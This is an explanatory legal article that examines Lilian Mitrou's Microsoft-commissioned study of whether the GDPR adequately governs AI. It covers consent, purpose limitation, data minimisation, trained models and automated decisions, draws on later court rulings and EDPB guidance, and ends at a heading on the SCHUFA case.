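# Lilian Mitrou's study of whether the GDPR is "Artificial Intelligence-proof"

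## What is the study, and what does "AI-proof" mean?

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is the European Union's general law on personal data. It has applied since May 2018, and its text does not mention artificial intelligence. *Data Protection, Artificial Intelligence and Cognitive Services* (2019), a 90-page legal study by Lilian Mitrou that Microsoft commissioned in 2018, examines whether the GDPR can nevertheless govern AI. Mitrou calls a law "AI-proof" if its existing rules are adequate to the challenges of AI, so that legislators need not add new principles. She goes through the GDPR's rules and finds difficulties with several, but concludes that the Regulation provides the means to deal with them.

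Mitrou teaches information and data protection law as a professor at the University of the Aegean and is also a visiting professor at the Athens University of Economics and Business. According to her university staff profile, *Mitrou Lilian*, she earned her doctorate in Frankfurt with a thesis on data protection models and authorities in West Germany and France.

SSRN, a repository where scholars post papers, lists Mitrou's study as written on 31 December 2018 and posted on 3 June 2019, while the cover is dated April 2019. The earliest date fits the contents best, since her newest sources are from autumn 2018. She was therefore writing about seven months after the GDPR began to apply and four years before ChatGPT. By 7 July 2026, SSRN had recorded 6,244 downloads of the paper and 16,371 views of its abstract. The Greek legal site e-Themis reposted the paper in March 2022 under the shorter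 title *Is GDPR Artificial Intelligence-Proof?*

### Sources and sponsor

The study is a legal analysis, with no experiments, interviews or product audits. Mitrou reads the GDPR's articles together with its recitals (the explanatory paragraphs before the articles), some case law and a good deal of scholarship. She also relies heavily on reports by regulators and public bodies, and cites four of them repeatedly: a 2017 report on big data and machine learning by the UK Information Commissioner's Office, a 2017 report on the ethics of algorithms by the French authority CNIL, a January 2018 report on AI and privacy by the Norwegian authority Datatilsynet, and a 2018 report for the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation whose membership extends well beyond the EU.

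Such reports are good evidence of how data protection regulators understood the law at the time. They do not bind courts, and in 2018 the courts had hardly begun to interpret the GDPR. Much of what Mitrou writes about its effect on AI is therefore informed prediction, which later rulings could confirm or contradict.

Mitrou discloses in her first footnote that Microsoft commissioned the study, and says that the views are her own and do not necessarily reflect the company's position. Microsoft had an interest in the answer because it sells the "cognitive services" named in her title, and a finding that existing law suffices would suit a company that would have to obey any new law. She repeatedly cites Microsoft's own book, *The Future Computed* (2018), for the claim that AI tools are valuable because human decision making is often imperfect, for the importance of users' trust, and for the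 company's six ethical principles for AI.

None of this shows that Microsoft steered the findings, and the study includes points that a seller of AI is unlikely to have asked for. For example, Mitrou doubts that people can meaningfully consent to AI processing, and she notes that Microsoft uses data from some of its cognitive services to improve its own products as well as to serve the customer. Microsoft's commissioning of the study is a reason to check her reasoning, which readers can do because it rests almost entirely on public texts.

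### Machine learning and cognitive services

Cognitive services are ready-made AI functions, such as speech recognition, translation or face recognition, that software developers build into their own products. Developers access them through an application programming interface (API), a fixed format in which one program sends requests to another. For example, a developer making a photo-album app might want it to group pictures by the people in them. She can have the app send each picture to a provider's servers, where software finds the faces, compares them and returns the groups, so she doesn't have to build a face-recognition system herself. Microsoft offered such services when Mitrou wrote, along with others meant to detect emotions from faces.

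In a conventional program, a programmer specifies every step. Mitrou borrows an example from the EU's Fundamental Rights Agency, in which a computer sorts a list of people by age. Nobody can write out such steps for telling one face from another, so the provider uses machine learning instead. It runs a training procedure that adjusts a model until its outputs fit a large collection of example pictures. The model then estimates how likely it is that two new pictures show the same person.

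Mitrou describes this as a move from deterministic to probabilistic algorithms, and adds that the output of the latter "is always changing" as the material they learn from changes. That is too strong for many systems, because a provider can freeze a model after training, and the same two photographs will then get the same score until the next version. Her legal point doesn't depend on this claim. If a system's behaviour comes from data about people, data protection law can apply at several points: when the provider trains the model on pictures of faces, when the app submits a user's album, and when the service returns a result that is new information about somebody. Mitrou calls personal information both the fuel and the by-product of AI applications, so she holds that the GDPR applies to the development of AI as well as its use.

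### Who is responsible for the photographs?

The GDPR assigns people and organisations to roles, and most of its duties depend on the role. The *data subject* is the person the data is about, which here means anyone whose face appears in the album, even if they have never opened the app. The *controller* is the person or body that decides why and how to process personal data. A *processor* handles the data on a controller's behalf.

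On Mitrou's reading, the developer is the controller because the developer decided that the app should recognise faces and chose the means. The provider is the developer's processor, as a cloud company would be. As controller, the developer must have a legal ground for the processing, obtain consent if that is the ground, follow the data protection principles, respect the data subjects' rights and be able to demonstrate compliance. The GDPR also places obligations directly on processors, which Mitrou considers new, so the provider cannot simply point to its contract with the developer.

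This division holds only while the provider uses the pictures solely to serve the developer. Once it keeps them to train its next model, it is pursuing its own purpose, and by the GDPR's definition whoever decides the purpose is a controller. As a controller, the provider needs its own legal ground for the training and owes the people in the photographs its own explanation. Mitrou classifies cognitive service providers as processors in one footnote and mentions Microsoft's reuse of customer data as training material in another, but does not connect the two.

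Being outside Europe does not exempt either company, since the GDPR also covers businesses elsewhere that offer goods or services to people in the EU, even free of charge, or that monitor their behaviour there. A user who sorts family pictures for purely personal or household purposes is exempt, but the companies that provide the means to sort them are not.

### A law that does not name the technology

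The GDPR's drafters deliberately left out AI, following a policy of technological neutrality. Recital 15 states that the protection of people should not depend on the techniques used. Mitrou traces the idea to a 1999 European Commission paper, according to which legislation should set objectives without imposing or favouring a particular technology. A neutral law regulates effects and risks, so in principle it makes no difference whether the photo app's provider compares faces by machine learning or by some method not yet invented.

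The main argument for drafting this way is that technology changes faster than legislation. Mitrou observes that mobile apps multiplied and cognitive services came on the market between the Commission's proposal for the GDPR and its adoption. A law written around the technology of the proposal would have been out of date by the time it was adopted. The Council of Europe report she draws on, Mantelero (2018), *Artificial Intelligence and Data Protection*, contains a more general version of this argument: broad principles can be interpreted to meet new circumstances, whereas detailed provisions cannot keep up with social and technical change.

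The drawback of technological neutrality is vagueness. Mitrou warns that some of the GDPR's terms may receive widely different interpretations over the years, creating legal uncertainty. She cites the legal writer R. Ali, who thought that technologically neutral rules can become so vague that applying them to a given technology is often guesswork. Mantelero, by contrast, considers the room that principles leave for local differences an advantage. That makes sense for the Council of Europe, with its wide variety of legal cultures, but the advantage is less obvious in an EU regulation, which is supposed to be the same law in every member state. If a French and an Irish regulator disagree about whether the provider's model contains personal data, flexible principles do not solve the developer's problem.

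Under Article 97, the Commission had to review the GDPR and report on it by May 2020, and must do so every four years after that. It must also propose amendments where developments in information technology make them necessary. The GDPR has no expiry date that would force legislators to look at it again.

### How far the definitions reach

Mitrou thinks the GDPR applies to AI mainly because it defines two terms broadly. One of them, *processing*, means any operation on personal data, from collection and storage to alteration, combination and erasure. She has no doubt that this includes every machine learning operation on such data, and her view is hard to dispute.

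*Personal data* means any information relating to an identified or identifiable living person. The difficult word is "identifiable". A person can be identifiable without being named. Under Recital 26, the test covers all the means that the controller or another person is reasonably likely to use to identify someone, including "singling out", which means picking one individual from the rest. If the photo app creates a folder called "Person 14", it has singled out Person 14, even if neither the developer nor the provider knows who she is. The result of the test can also change as technology improves. The Article 29 Working Party, the former joint body of EU data protection regulators, advised anyone planning to store data for ten years to consider whether identification might become possible in the ninth. Anonymous data fall outside the law, but a picture that is anonymous today may not stay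 anonymous as face recognition improves.

Mitrou quotes one critic of this breadth, the legal scholar Nadezhda Purtova, who thinks one can plausibly argue that in a sufficiently digitised environment any data are personal, including data about weather and waste water. Breadth also settles only whether the law applies. To be AI-proof in Mitrou's sense, the GDPR must be "applicable to AI" and must also regulate cognitive services effectively. The second test is much harder, because a law can cover people's data and still give them little useful protection, or require developers to do something that machine learning cannot deliver.

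### *EDPS v SRB*: identifiable by whom?

Even the easier test has proved less settled than the broad wording suggests. In September 2025, the EU's highest court ruled in *EDPS v SRB* on *pseudonymised* data, in which codes replace names and someone keeps the key separately (Court of Justice of the European Union, *Judgment of the Court in Case C-413/23 P*, 2025).

The Single Resolution Board (SRB), the EU agency that deals with failing banks, invited former shareholders and creditors of Banco Popular to comment on a preliminary decision about their compensation. It passed some comments to the consultancy Deloitte with a random 33-character code in place of each commenter's identity. Deloitte had no access to the identifying records. Some commenters complained that the SRB had never told them that Deloitte would receive their data. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), who oversees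 the EU's own institutions, agreed with them. The EU's General Court then annulled his decision in part, and he appealed.

The Court of Justice set aside the General Court's judgment but did not accept all of the EDPS's arguments. It held that a personal opinion necessarily relates to the person who expresses it. However, pseudonymised data are not personal data in every case and for everyone. If the coding really prevents a recipient from identifying who wrote the comments, the data may not be personal for that recipient. The duty to inform people arises when the controller collects the data, and it is judged from the controller's position. The SRB held the key, so it had to name Deloitte as a recipient whether or not the comments were personal data for Deloitte.

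The Court was interpreting the regulation that binds EU institutions, not the GDPR, but the two define personal data in essentially the same way, as the Court noted and as Stalla-Bourdillon (2025) points out in *Between Nuance and Caution*, a commentary on the judgment. She identifies two conditions that must both be met before a recipient can treat coded data as non-personal. The recipient must be unable to undo the protective measures, and those measures must in fact prevent it from attributing the data to a person in other ways, such as cross-checking against other information.

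If the photo app's developer replaces her users' names with codes before sending their pictures, the provider may well meet the first condition, because it lacks the key. The second is much harder to meet with faces, because a provider that holds or can find other pictures of the same people may be able to match them. A table of coded usage statistics would be more likely to meet it. In either case, the developer must tell her users about the provider when she collects the data. The EDPS had also argued that Deloitte was merely a processor, whose position should not be separated from the controller's at all. The Court declined to examine this argument, which bears directly on cognitive services, so the question remains open. Stalla-Bourdillon notes that UK guidance already excludes processors from this recipient-by-recipient approach.

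The judgment corrects Mitrou on a detail. Citing other scholars, she had written that reference numbers which need additional information to identify someone are merely pseudonymised and so count as personal information. That is now safe to say for whoever holds the key, but not automatically for anyone else. The judgment also supports her broader warning about vague terms. The disputed wording dates in substance from the EU's 1995 Data Protection Directive, and thirty years later a regulator and two courts still read it in three different ways. Mitrou expects the definition's flexibility to provide lasting protection, but courts can use it to narrow the law's reach as well as to extend it. Stalla-Bourdillon sees this as a danger for profiling in particular, if lawyers adopt a formal definition that understates the harm of singling people out.

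Legislators may still change the definition of personal data. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed, in its Digital Omnibus package, that data should not necessarily count as personal merely because they could be used to identify someone. The EU's data protection authorities objected, and the position that member states agreed in October 2026 keeps the existing definition and adds standards for pseudonymisation, as White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*. That position would also clarify when a person is identifiable, according to *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* (2026), in The Brussels Times. The European Parliament had not settled its own position at that point, and could not begin negotiations with the member states until it did.

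## Can machine learning respect the rules on consent, purpose and quantity of data?

Under Article 6 of the GDPR, every controller needs a legal ground for processing personal data. The person's consent is one of six. The others cover processing that is necessary for a contract, a legal obligation, a public task, someone's vital interests, or the legitimate interests of the controller or a third party. The controller must also keep to the purpose it collected the data for and use no more data than it needs. Mitrou sees problems for machine learning with each of these requirements, beginning with consent.

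### Consent to uses that nobody has foreseen

Valid consent must be freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous, and expressed by a statement or a clear affirmative action. A pre-ticked box does not count, and neither does installing an app. People who post about themselves on social media have not agreed to further uses of their posts. For consent to be informed, the person must know at least who the controller is, what categories of data it will process and for which purposes.

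Online consent worked poorly even without AI. Mitrou cites an estimate from the European Data Protection Supervisor that reading the terms of online services would take a person 25 days a year. Machine learning adds a problem that shorter notices would not solve. Much of its value lies in correlations that nobody was looking for, so a controller may not know, when it asks for consent, how it will later want to use the data. The developer of the photo app can ask her users to agree to the grouping of faces, but she cannot get specific consent to uses that the provider's engineers have not yet thought of. People who appear in the pictures but have never opened the app cannot give consent through it at all.

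Mitrou reports a proposal from the UK Information Commissioner for "graduated consent", in which a company asks again each time it wants to use data in a new way, for example when an app first wants to share a user's location. This would help where the company is in regular contact with its users and knows what the new use is, but it would do little for bystanders. Mitrou considers it highly questionable whether consent is an adequate legal ground here, though she also cites the scholar Kaori Ishii, who regards it as the last stronghold of people's control over their own decisions.

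### Withdrawing data from a trained model

People can withdraw their consent, and controllers must build systems that can comply. Controllers can easily delete a photograph from a database, but removing its influence from a model trained on it is harder. Training has already adjusted the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to fit that photograph along with all the others.

Mitrou reports two technical remedies. The controller can isolate or delete the "strand of learning" that came from the withdrawn data, or it can retrain the model on a dataset without them. A neural network usually has no separate strand to delete, because each picture slightly changes a great many parameters and other pictures change the same ones. Retraining works, but it is expensive. In *Reviving Purpose Limitation and Data Minimisation in Data-Driven Systems*, a 2021 study by a computer scientist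 and a lawyer, Biega and Finck say that one of the main obstacles to compliance is the lack of any practical way to remove personal data from trained models without considerable expense and environmental harm. Small companies have a further problem, since each withdrawal removes a larger share of their data and may skew what is left.

The legal writer M. Humerick, whom Mitrou cites, would let controllers keep whatever the model had learned before the data were erased, to avoid "forced amnesia". Article 7(3) already provides part of this, since withdrawing consent does not make earlier processing, including training, unlawful. Whether the controller may keep using the model depends on whether the model still contains personal data, which Mitrou's discussion of withdrawal leaves open.

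The Irish regulator put this question to the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), the joint body of EU regulators that replaced the Article 29 Working Party. It had reported that national authorities had no common position. In *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), the EDPB concluded that a model trained on personal data is not always anonymous, because information about people can remain "absorbed" in its parameters even if nobody designed the model to reveal it. A model counts as anonymous only if there is an insignificant likelihood that someone could extract such information directly, or obtain it through queries, intentionally or not, by any means reasonably likely to be used. One known attack, membership inference, tests whether a particular person's data were in the training set.

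Some models cannot be anonymous because of what they are designed to do, such as one tuned to imitate a particular person's voice. Regulators are to judge the rest case by case from the controller's documentation, including the results of attacks it has tried on its own model. If the photo app's provider can show that its model is anonymous, it may keep the model after a person withdraws consent, much as Humerick wanted. Otherwise, it is still processing that person's data and must erase them unless it has another legal ground.

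The Opinion predates *EDPS v SRB*, in which the Court of Justice held that coded data can be personal for one holder and not for another. By the same reasoning, a model might be personal data for its developer, who can inspect the parameters, but not for a customer who can only send it queries. The Maltese authority, the IDPC, says in *EDPB sheds light on anonymisation and web scraping for generative AI* (2026) that the guidelines on anonymisation the regulators adopted in July 2026 take the judgment into account.

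### The turn to legitimate interests

Since consent is so doubtful, Mitrou expected organisations to rely on legitimate interests instead. This ground requires that the controller or a third party has a legitimate interest, that the processing is necessary for it, and that the interests and rights of the data subjects do not override it. The controller weighs these interests itself and must be able to defend the result. Mitrou quotes the UK regulator's view that, to be necessary, the processing must be "more than just potentially interesting".

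Her forecast was right. Developers of generative AI train their models largely on text and images that programs copy from websites, a practice known as web scraping. According to the EDPB's *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026), private companies often rely on legitimate interests as their legal basis for scraping. The law firm Slaughter and May, in its commentary *Caught in the web*, reads the guidelines as effectively ruling out consent, because a scraper has no direct relationship with the people concerned and cannot ask them all. The guidelines are still a draft, and the EDPB took comments on them until 30 October 2026. The UK regulator set out its own expectations of generative AI developers that month. Jameson, in *Mind the gap*, finds them broadly in line with the EU's, with differences over documentation and sensitive data.

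The regulators are wary of the reasoning Mitrou describes, in which a controller moves to legitimate interests because consent is too hard. The final version of the EDPB's *Guidelines 1/2024* (2026), on legitimate interests, warns against choosing this ground automatically because it seems less constraining, but also says that it is not just a last resort.

Opinion 28/2024 applies the three conditions to AI models. The EDPB accepts that developing a chatbot can be a legitimate interest, provided that the interest is lawful, clearly articulated and real. The processing is unnecessary if the developer could achieve the same purpose with a model that involves no personal data. When the developer's interest is weighed against people's rights and interests, much depends on what those people could reasonably expect: whether their data were public, what privacy settings the website offered, whether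 they had any relationship with the developer, and whether they knew that the data were online. A developer with a weak case can strengthen it by going beyond its legal duties, for example by offering an unconditional opt-out before training starts or excluding websites whose operators object to scraping.

The Higher Regional Court of Cologne had to apply these conditions five months later. Meta planned to train its AI on the public posts of adult Facebook and Instagram users from 27 May 2025, and the consumer association of North Rhine-Westphalia asked the court to stop it. According to heise online's *Urgent decision*, the association argued that data in the AI "can only be retrieved with difficulty", which is the withdrawal problem again. Meta relied on its economic interest in developing and marketing a new AI product, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2025).

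On 23 May the court ruled for Meta. It noted that Meta had announced the processing in 2024 and had told users of their right to object. Mondaq's *AI models may be trained with publicly available data from social networks* adds that Meta's interest prevailed even though the posts might include sensitive data and data about minors, and predicts criticism of this point. Another law firm, Freshfields (2025), finds the decision convincing and consistent with Opinion 28/2024.

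The ruling is a limited precedent. The court made only a preliminary review in expedited proceedings, as Digital Policy Alert's *Cologne Higher Regional Court issued a decision* records, and other courts are free to disagree. The ruling is weakest on people who appear in posts they did not write. An account holder who receives a notice can object, but a child whose parents post about her is unlikely to know there is anything to object to. EU governments want to make such training easier by amending the GDPR, as Rudl reports in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026).

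### Reusing voice recordings

Purpose limitation applies whatever the legal ground for processing. A controller must collect data for specified, explicit and legitimate purposes, and may not process them further in ways incompatible with those purposes. Mitrou writes that this principle "seems to be at odds" with AI, which often gets its value from using old data for new purposes. But the GDPR permits compatible reuse, and she takes the factors for judging compatibility from Recital 50.

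Mitrou illustrates them with a voice assistant, such as Siri or Alexa, that records people's commands to carry them out. The company later analyses the recordings for biometric traits, the physical features of a voice that can identify the speaker.

- **Link between the purposes.** To turn off a light, the assistant needs to know what somebody said. The physical features of the voice are irrelevant to that.
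- **Context and expectations.** People give commands at home, to a device they bought for convenience. Few would expect the company to study their voices.
- **Nature of the data.** Biometric data that serve to identify a person are among the special categories that Article 9 protects more strictly.
- **Consequences.** A voice profile could identify the speaker in other recordings for years, and nobody can change their voice as they would a password.
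- **Safeguards.** The company could keep the profile on the device and delete it soon. That would reduce the harm, but the other factors would still count against the reuse.

Mitrou simply states that purpose limitation prohibits this use of the recordings, and the factors support her. Applying them would lead to a different conclusion if the company used the same recordings to make the assistant misunderstand fewer commands. The two purposes would then be closely linked and the consequences mild, so the company would have a much better case.

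Some reuse is unexpected but beneficial. Biega and Finck mention recordings from voice-operated devices that are used to train algorithms to predict the speaker's health. A benefit to medicine is not one of the factors Recital 50 lists for judging compatibility, although a benefit to the speaker would count among the consequences of the reuse. If the reuse is incompatible, Mitrou writes, the controller has to find a new legal ground, "such as a distinct, new consent". The controller has fewer options than her wording suggests, because Article 6(4) exempts from the compatibility test only reuse that rests on consent or on certain laws. The controller could not rely on its legitimate interests and would have to ask for consent, with all the weaknesses Mitrou has described.

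The principle is hardest to apply when a developer builds a general-purpose model without deciding what it is for. The EDPB did not address compatibility in its 2024 Opinion, but it wrote that regulators should expect some detail about the purpose even while a model is in development. Examples include the type of model, its expected functions and whether the developer plans to sell it. Slaughter and May note that the 2026 scraping guidelines go further and explain how a developer can state its interest when the end use is undecided.

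### Where does research stop?

Scientific research and statistics are exempt from the ban on incompatible reuse if the controller applies the safeguards in Article 89. Recital 159 defines research broadly enough to include technological development and privately funded work, so a company that trains a voice model on old recordings could try to claim the exemption. Mitrou reports that the Norwegian regulator, Datatilsynet, objects that AI models improve continuously as they receive more data, and that it is hard to tell "where research stops and usage begins".

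A provider that freezes its model after training can at least name the day training stopped. But that date doesn't settle the matter if the provider then collects its customers' data to train the next version, and it doesn't establish whether building a commercial product was research in the first place. Recital 162 sets a clearer limit for statistics. The result must not be personal data, and nobody may use it to support decisions about a particular person. A company could therefore use the exemption to count how many recordings contain a cough, but not to build a tool that tells a given speaker she may be ill.

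### How much data is necessary?

Data minimisation requires personal data to be adequate, relevant and limited to what is necessary for the purpose. Mitrou calls this "almost by definition" opposed to big data analytics and machine learning, which she thinks depend on excessive collection. She also cites the UK regulator's view that the amount of data alone does not determine whether it is excessive, since a large dataset may be necessary and a small one excessive. Controllers still may not keep data "in reserve".

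To show that the problem is real, she cites a survey in which 72% of businesses in the UK, France and Germany said they had gathered data they did not later use. The figure is not about machine learning, and it fits poorly with the idea that the conflict exists by definition. Businesses that never used the data could have done without them, so minimisation would have done them little harm.

Mitrou describes the Norwegian regulator's practical method for limiting training data. A developer should start with a small amount and watch the model's accuracy as she adds more. When accuracy stops improving, further data are hard to justify. The method works best if she decides beforehand how accurate the model must be for its purpose, because otherwise any small gain becomes a reason to add more.

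Processing can satisfy purpose limitation without satisfying data minimisation. Suppose that the photo app collected each user's complete location history because it made the guesses about faces slightly better. The purpose would be the one that users were told about, but the quantity of data would be disproportionate to it. Mitrou nevertheless reports, without objecting, the view of the legal writer M. Butterworth that processing which satisfies purpose limitation will satisfy data minimisation too. A page earlier, she writes that even adequate and relevant data are excessive if they interfere disproportionately with people's rights. Only the converse of Butterworth's view is sound. Data minimisation requires purpose limitation, because nobody can say how much data is necessary without a definite purpose.

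Storage limitation applies the same idea to time, so controllers may keep data in identifiable form only for as long as the purpose requires, with exceptions for archives, research and statistics. Biega and Finck point to simulations in which recommendation systems worked well on recent data alone. They also cite Google's 2020 decision to delete new users' web activity after 3 or 18 months by default as a sign that discarding old data may be workable in industry too.

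### An experiment with film ratings

Biega and Finck claim more broadly that such systems could technically use much less data than they do. Part of their evidence comes from *Operationalizing the Legal Principle of Data Minimization for Personalization* (Biega, Potash and colleagues, 2020), which reports an experiment they ran with three colleagues. Four of the five worked at Microsoft Research.

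The team took about 170,000 film ratings, on a scale from 0.5 to 5, by some 2,500 people who had each rated at least 45 films. The recommendation system kept the full data of 70% of these people. For each of the others, the researchers set aside 30% of the ratings as a test and gave the system only a few of the rest, chosen at random. The system then predicted the test ratings using one of two standard methods. "Nearest neighbours" predicts a person's rating of a film from those of the 30 most similar users who have rated it, while "matrix factorisation" describes each person and each film by 30 numbers and combines them. The table gives the root mean square error, which is the square root of the average squared difference between predicted and actual ratings.

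| Ratings the system saw per person | Share withheld | Error, nearest neighbours | Error, matrix factorisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 1.062 | 0.876 |
| 3 | 96% | 1.051 | 0.861 |
| 7 | 90% | 1.013 | 0.843 |
| 15 | 79% | 0.963 | 0.828 |
| All | 0% | 0.915 | 0.818 |

With 15 ratings per person, the error rose by about 5% for nearest neighbours and 1% for matrix factorisation. For matrix factorisation, the quality of the top ten recommendations did not change significantly even with only one rating per person. Trends were similar in a second dataset, of ratings of places on Google.

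These results are less dramatic than "99% withheld" sounds. The system still learned about films from the full data of 70% of the users. The ratings were also easy to guess roughly, because 61% of them were 3, 3.5 or 4. And the averages hid substantial losses for some individuals. Biega and colleagues therefore distinguish two standards. Under "global" minimisation, the system uses the smallest number of ratings per person that keeps the drop in average quality within a set threshold. Under "per-user" minimisation, the drop must stay within the threshold for every person, which requires more data.

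The GDPR does not specify which standard applies, or how much loss of quality a controller must accept. The EDPB says in its Opinion that a less intrusive alternative must achieve the purpose "just as effectively". A strict reading would let the film service keep every rating that reduces its error even slightly. But a footnote in the same Opinion quotes an adviser to the Court of Justice who, in a 2008 case about a register of foreigners, considered it enough that the alternative could "perform adequately". Under that standard, the service would probably have to manage with far fewer ratings.

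Biega and Finck see this lack of concrete guidance as one obstacle to minimisation. Another is the conflict with fairness, since a company that deletes sensitive attributes may no longer be able to check whether its system discriminates. They also blame weak enforcement. Ireland's Data Protection Commission, which supervises many of the largest technology companies, relies partly on voluntary talks before a product's launch (*Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation*, 2026). Such talks can prevent excessive collection, but only by companies that take part.

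Evidence from film ratings does not easily apply to large generative models, which the EDPB acknowledges need vast amounts of data from diverse sources. Its scraping guidelines therefore focus on which data to select. Developers should set precise criteria before collecting data, filter out certain categories, exclude websites that typically contain them, and replace real data with synthetic data where feasible. Privacy World's *Regulating the Irreversible* (2026) complains of a gap between the difficulties regulators admit and the requirements they still impose.

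### Models trained unlawfully

If a developer trains a model without a valid legal ground, regulators can fine the developer, restrict the processing, or order the erasure of some or all of the training data. According to the EDPB, they can even order the developer to erase the model itself, if that is proportionate. Regulators consider whether the model could be retrained when they judge proportionality, so retraining, one of Mitrou's two remedies for withdrawn consent, may also save a developer from losing its model.

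The effect of unlawful training on later use of the model depends on whether the model still contains personal data. If it does and the same company keeps using it, regulators decide case by case, and the unlawful training counts against the company when it invokes legitimate interests. A company that acquires such a model must make its own checks. If the photo app's developer licensed a face-recognition model and ran it herself, she would need to ask where the training pictures came from and whether a court or regulator had found an infringement.

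If the model is truly anonymous, the EDPB considers that the GDPR does not apply to its operation and that the unlawful training does not affect later use. This gives developers an incentive to train first and anonymise afterwards. The incentive is limited because developers must prove that the model is anonymous, and regulators can still impose penalties for the original training.

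## What can people learn about, and contest in, a decision made by an algorithm?

A bank may have a legal ground for using a loan applicant's data, use it for a definite purpose and collect no more than it needs, yet still refuse her the loan for a bad reason. She needs to be able to find out why and have someone reconsider the refusal. Mitrou looks for these protections in the GDPR's principles of fairness, accuracy and transparency, and in Article 22, which restricts solely automated decisions.

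Many such decisions rest on *profiling*, which the GDPR defines as the automated processing of personal data to evaluate aspects of a person, for example to predict her work performance, economic situation, health or reliability. A credit score is a profile, and so is an estimate that a job applicant will resign within a year. The GDPR does not prohibit profiling as such, but its usual rules on processing personal data apply.

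### How a profile can be wrong

Many of the risks begin with the training data. In an example Mitrou takes from Microsoft's *The Future Computed*, an employer screens applicants with a system trained on public employment records. Most software developers in the records are men, so the system may favour men for developer jobs, even if nobody intended it to. The people who build a model can also introduce bias when they choose which characteristics it considers.

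Another risk is mistaking correlation for cause. A model may predict that a woman is less likely to suit a chief executive's job. The records may support the correlation, but the cause may be that fewer women have had the chance to reach such jobs. If an employer rejects women because of the prediction, those decisions add to the records that produced it.

The accuracy principle requires personal data, such as a bank applicant's date of birth, to be correct and, where necessary, up to date. Mitrou points out that correct data can still lead to wrong predictions if they are unrepresentative. She also cites M. Butterworth, who observes that developers can check training data for bias and gaps, but not for accuracy about the person whose future the model predicts, because the predicted event, such as the applicant defaulting next year, has not happened yet.

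Her loan example, also from Microsoft, shows how a score can be misread. If 100 applicants each have a "70 percent risk of default" and the figure is right, about 70 of them would default. A loan officer who takes the score to mean simply "bad credit risk" and refuses them all would also turn away the roughly 30 who would have repaid.

An officer who understood the figure perfectly would probably refuse these applicants too, so the example does not really depend on a misreading. If each loan were for €1,000 and earned €100 in interest, the 30 good loans would bring in €3,000, while the 70 bad ones could lose up to €70,000. The score is accurate and the bank's use of it is rational, yet 30 people who would have repaid are refused because of how others like them behave. The accuracy principle does little to help them. They need a chance to give the bank information about themselves that the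 model did not use, and to do that they have to know what it used.

The fairness principle might help people if its meaning were clearer. Mitrou calls fairness "quite difficult to define". Häuselmann (2024) argues in a Leiden doctoral thesis, *EU privacy and data protection law applied to AI*, that this vagueness makes individuals and regulators less likely to enforce the principle. Mitrou turns to Recital 71 for something more definite. Under it, controllers should use appropriate statistical procedures for profiling, minimise errors and prevent discriminatory effects. She writes that the GDPR "requires" the prevention of discrimination, although the recital's verb is "should".

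### An explanation in words

Under Articles 13 and 14, a controller that makes automated decisions covered by Article 22 must tell people so. It must also give them "meaningful information about the logic involved" and describe the significance and likely consequences of the processing for them. Article 13 applies when the controller collects the data directly from the person, and Article 14 when it gets the data elsewhere.

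Mitrou judges what is "meaningful" from the point of view of the person concerned. She follows the French regulator, CNIL, which wants everyone to be able to understand the general logic of an algorithm, explained in words rather than code. A bank that published every parameter of its model would explain nothing to most applicants. Telling them only that the bank uses AI would not help them either, a point made in the Council of Europe report she cites.

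Mitrou lists several obstacles to explaining an algorithm's decision. A full account of a model may reveal trade secrets or infringe intellectual property. State secrets and other public interests can also prevent disclosure. If a tax authority disclosed which entries on a return it treats as signs of fraud, people who evade tax would avoid those entries. Other obstacles are technical: a model's logic may not be expressible in human terms, some systems involve randomness, and developers keep updating their models.

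These obstacles are not equally serious. A bank can deal with updates by keeping a copy of the version that made the decision. Mitrou cites the Norwegian regulator's view that a company may not use trade secrets to withhold everything, and that it can usually tell a person what she needs to know without revealing them. Experts disagreed most about opaque models. Mitrou cites the legal scholar Chris Reed, who thought it might be impossible to explain a neural network's decision at all, and Paul Nemitz, who rejected such claims because research on interpretable AI was already under way. Whether such a decision can be explained depends largely on what counts as an explanation, which the courts had not yet settled.

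The duties in Articles 13 and 14 are also limited by their timing. A controller that informs people when it collects their data has not yet decided anything about them, so it can only describe how the system works in general. An applicant whom the bank has refused wants to know about her own case, which that description does not cover.

### Article 22, step by step

Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision that rests solely on automated processing and either has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The Commission has since proposed to amend the article.

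Article 22 covers solely automated decisions. Mitrou adopts the Norwegian regulator's test, under which a human's involvement takes a decision outside the article only if that person has independently assessed the underlying data and has the authority to re-examine the model's recommendation. A bank employee who clicks "confirm" on every refusal does not meet this test, and even a conscientious employee may struggle to. Mitrou cites Kuner and colleagues, who doubt that anyone can meaningfully review a process built on outside data and opaque models. She also cites the Council of Europe report's view that a model's apparent mathematical objectivity and the employee's junior position make it harder to depart from the recommendation.

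**Legal or similarly significant effects.** A decision has legal effects if it changes someone's rights or duties, for example by denying them unemployment benefit or entry to a country. The standard examples of similarly significant effects are the automatic refusal of an online credit application and recruitment without human involvement. Mitrou adds a speeding fine based solely on a camera image, although a fine has a legal effect because it creates a duty to pay. A photo app's decision to put a face in the wrong folder normally has neither kind of effect.

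The exceptions allow a controller to make such decisions if they are necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises them and provides suitable safeguards, or if the person explicitly consents. A controller may use sensitive data, such as health records, in these decisions only with explicit consent or for reasons of substantial public interest laid down in law. Mitrou reports criticism of the consent exception in particular, because it is doubtful whether people can give informed consent to a process that nobody can explain to them.

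A controller that relies on a contract or consent must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express her point of view and contest the decision. One of the 30 creditworthy applicants could tell a bank employee about a new job that the model did not take into account. The bank must let her contest the refusal, but it may refuse her again.

Directly after listing the exceptions, Mitrou writes that "data subjects also have a right to object to automated processing", as if this right followed from them. It is a separate right under Article 21, and it covers processing based on a public task or on legitimate interests, whether or not that processing leads to an automated decision. Once a person objects on grounds relating to her own situation, the controller must stop processing her data unless it shows compelling grounds that override her interests, or needs the data for legal claims.

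If a bank refuses an applicant through an automated decision that is necessary for entering into a contract, she has the safeguards of Article 22 but no right to object under Article 21. She can, however, object to a credit agency holding data about her on the basis of its legitimate interests, even before anyone has made a decision.

### SCHUFA: when a score is a decision

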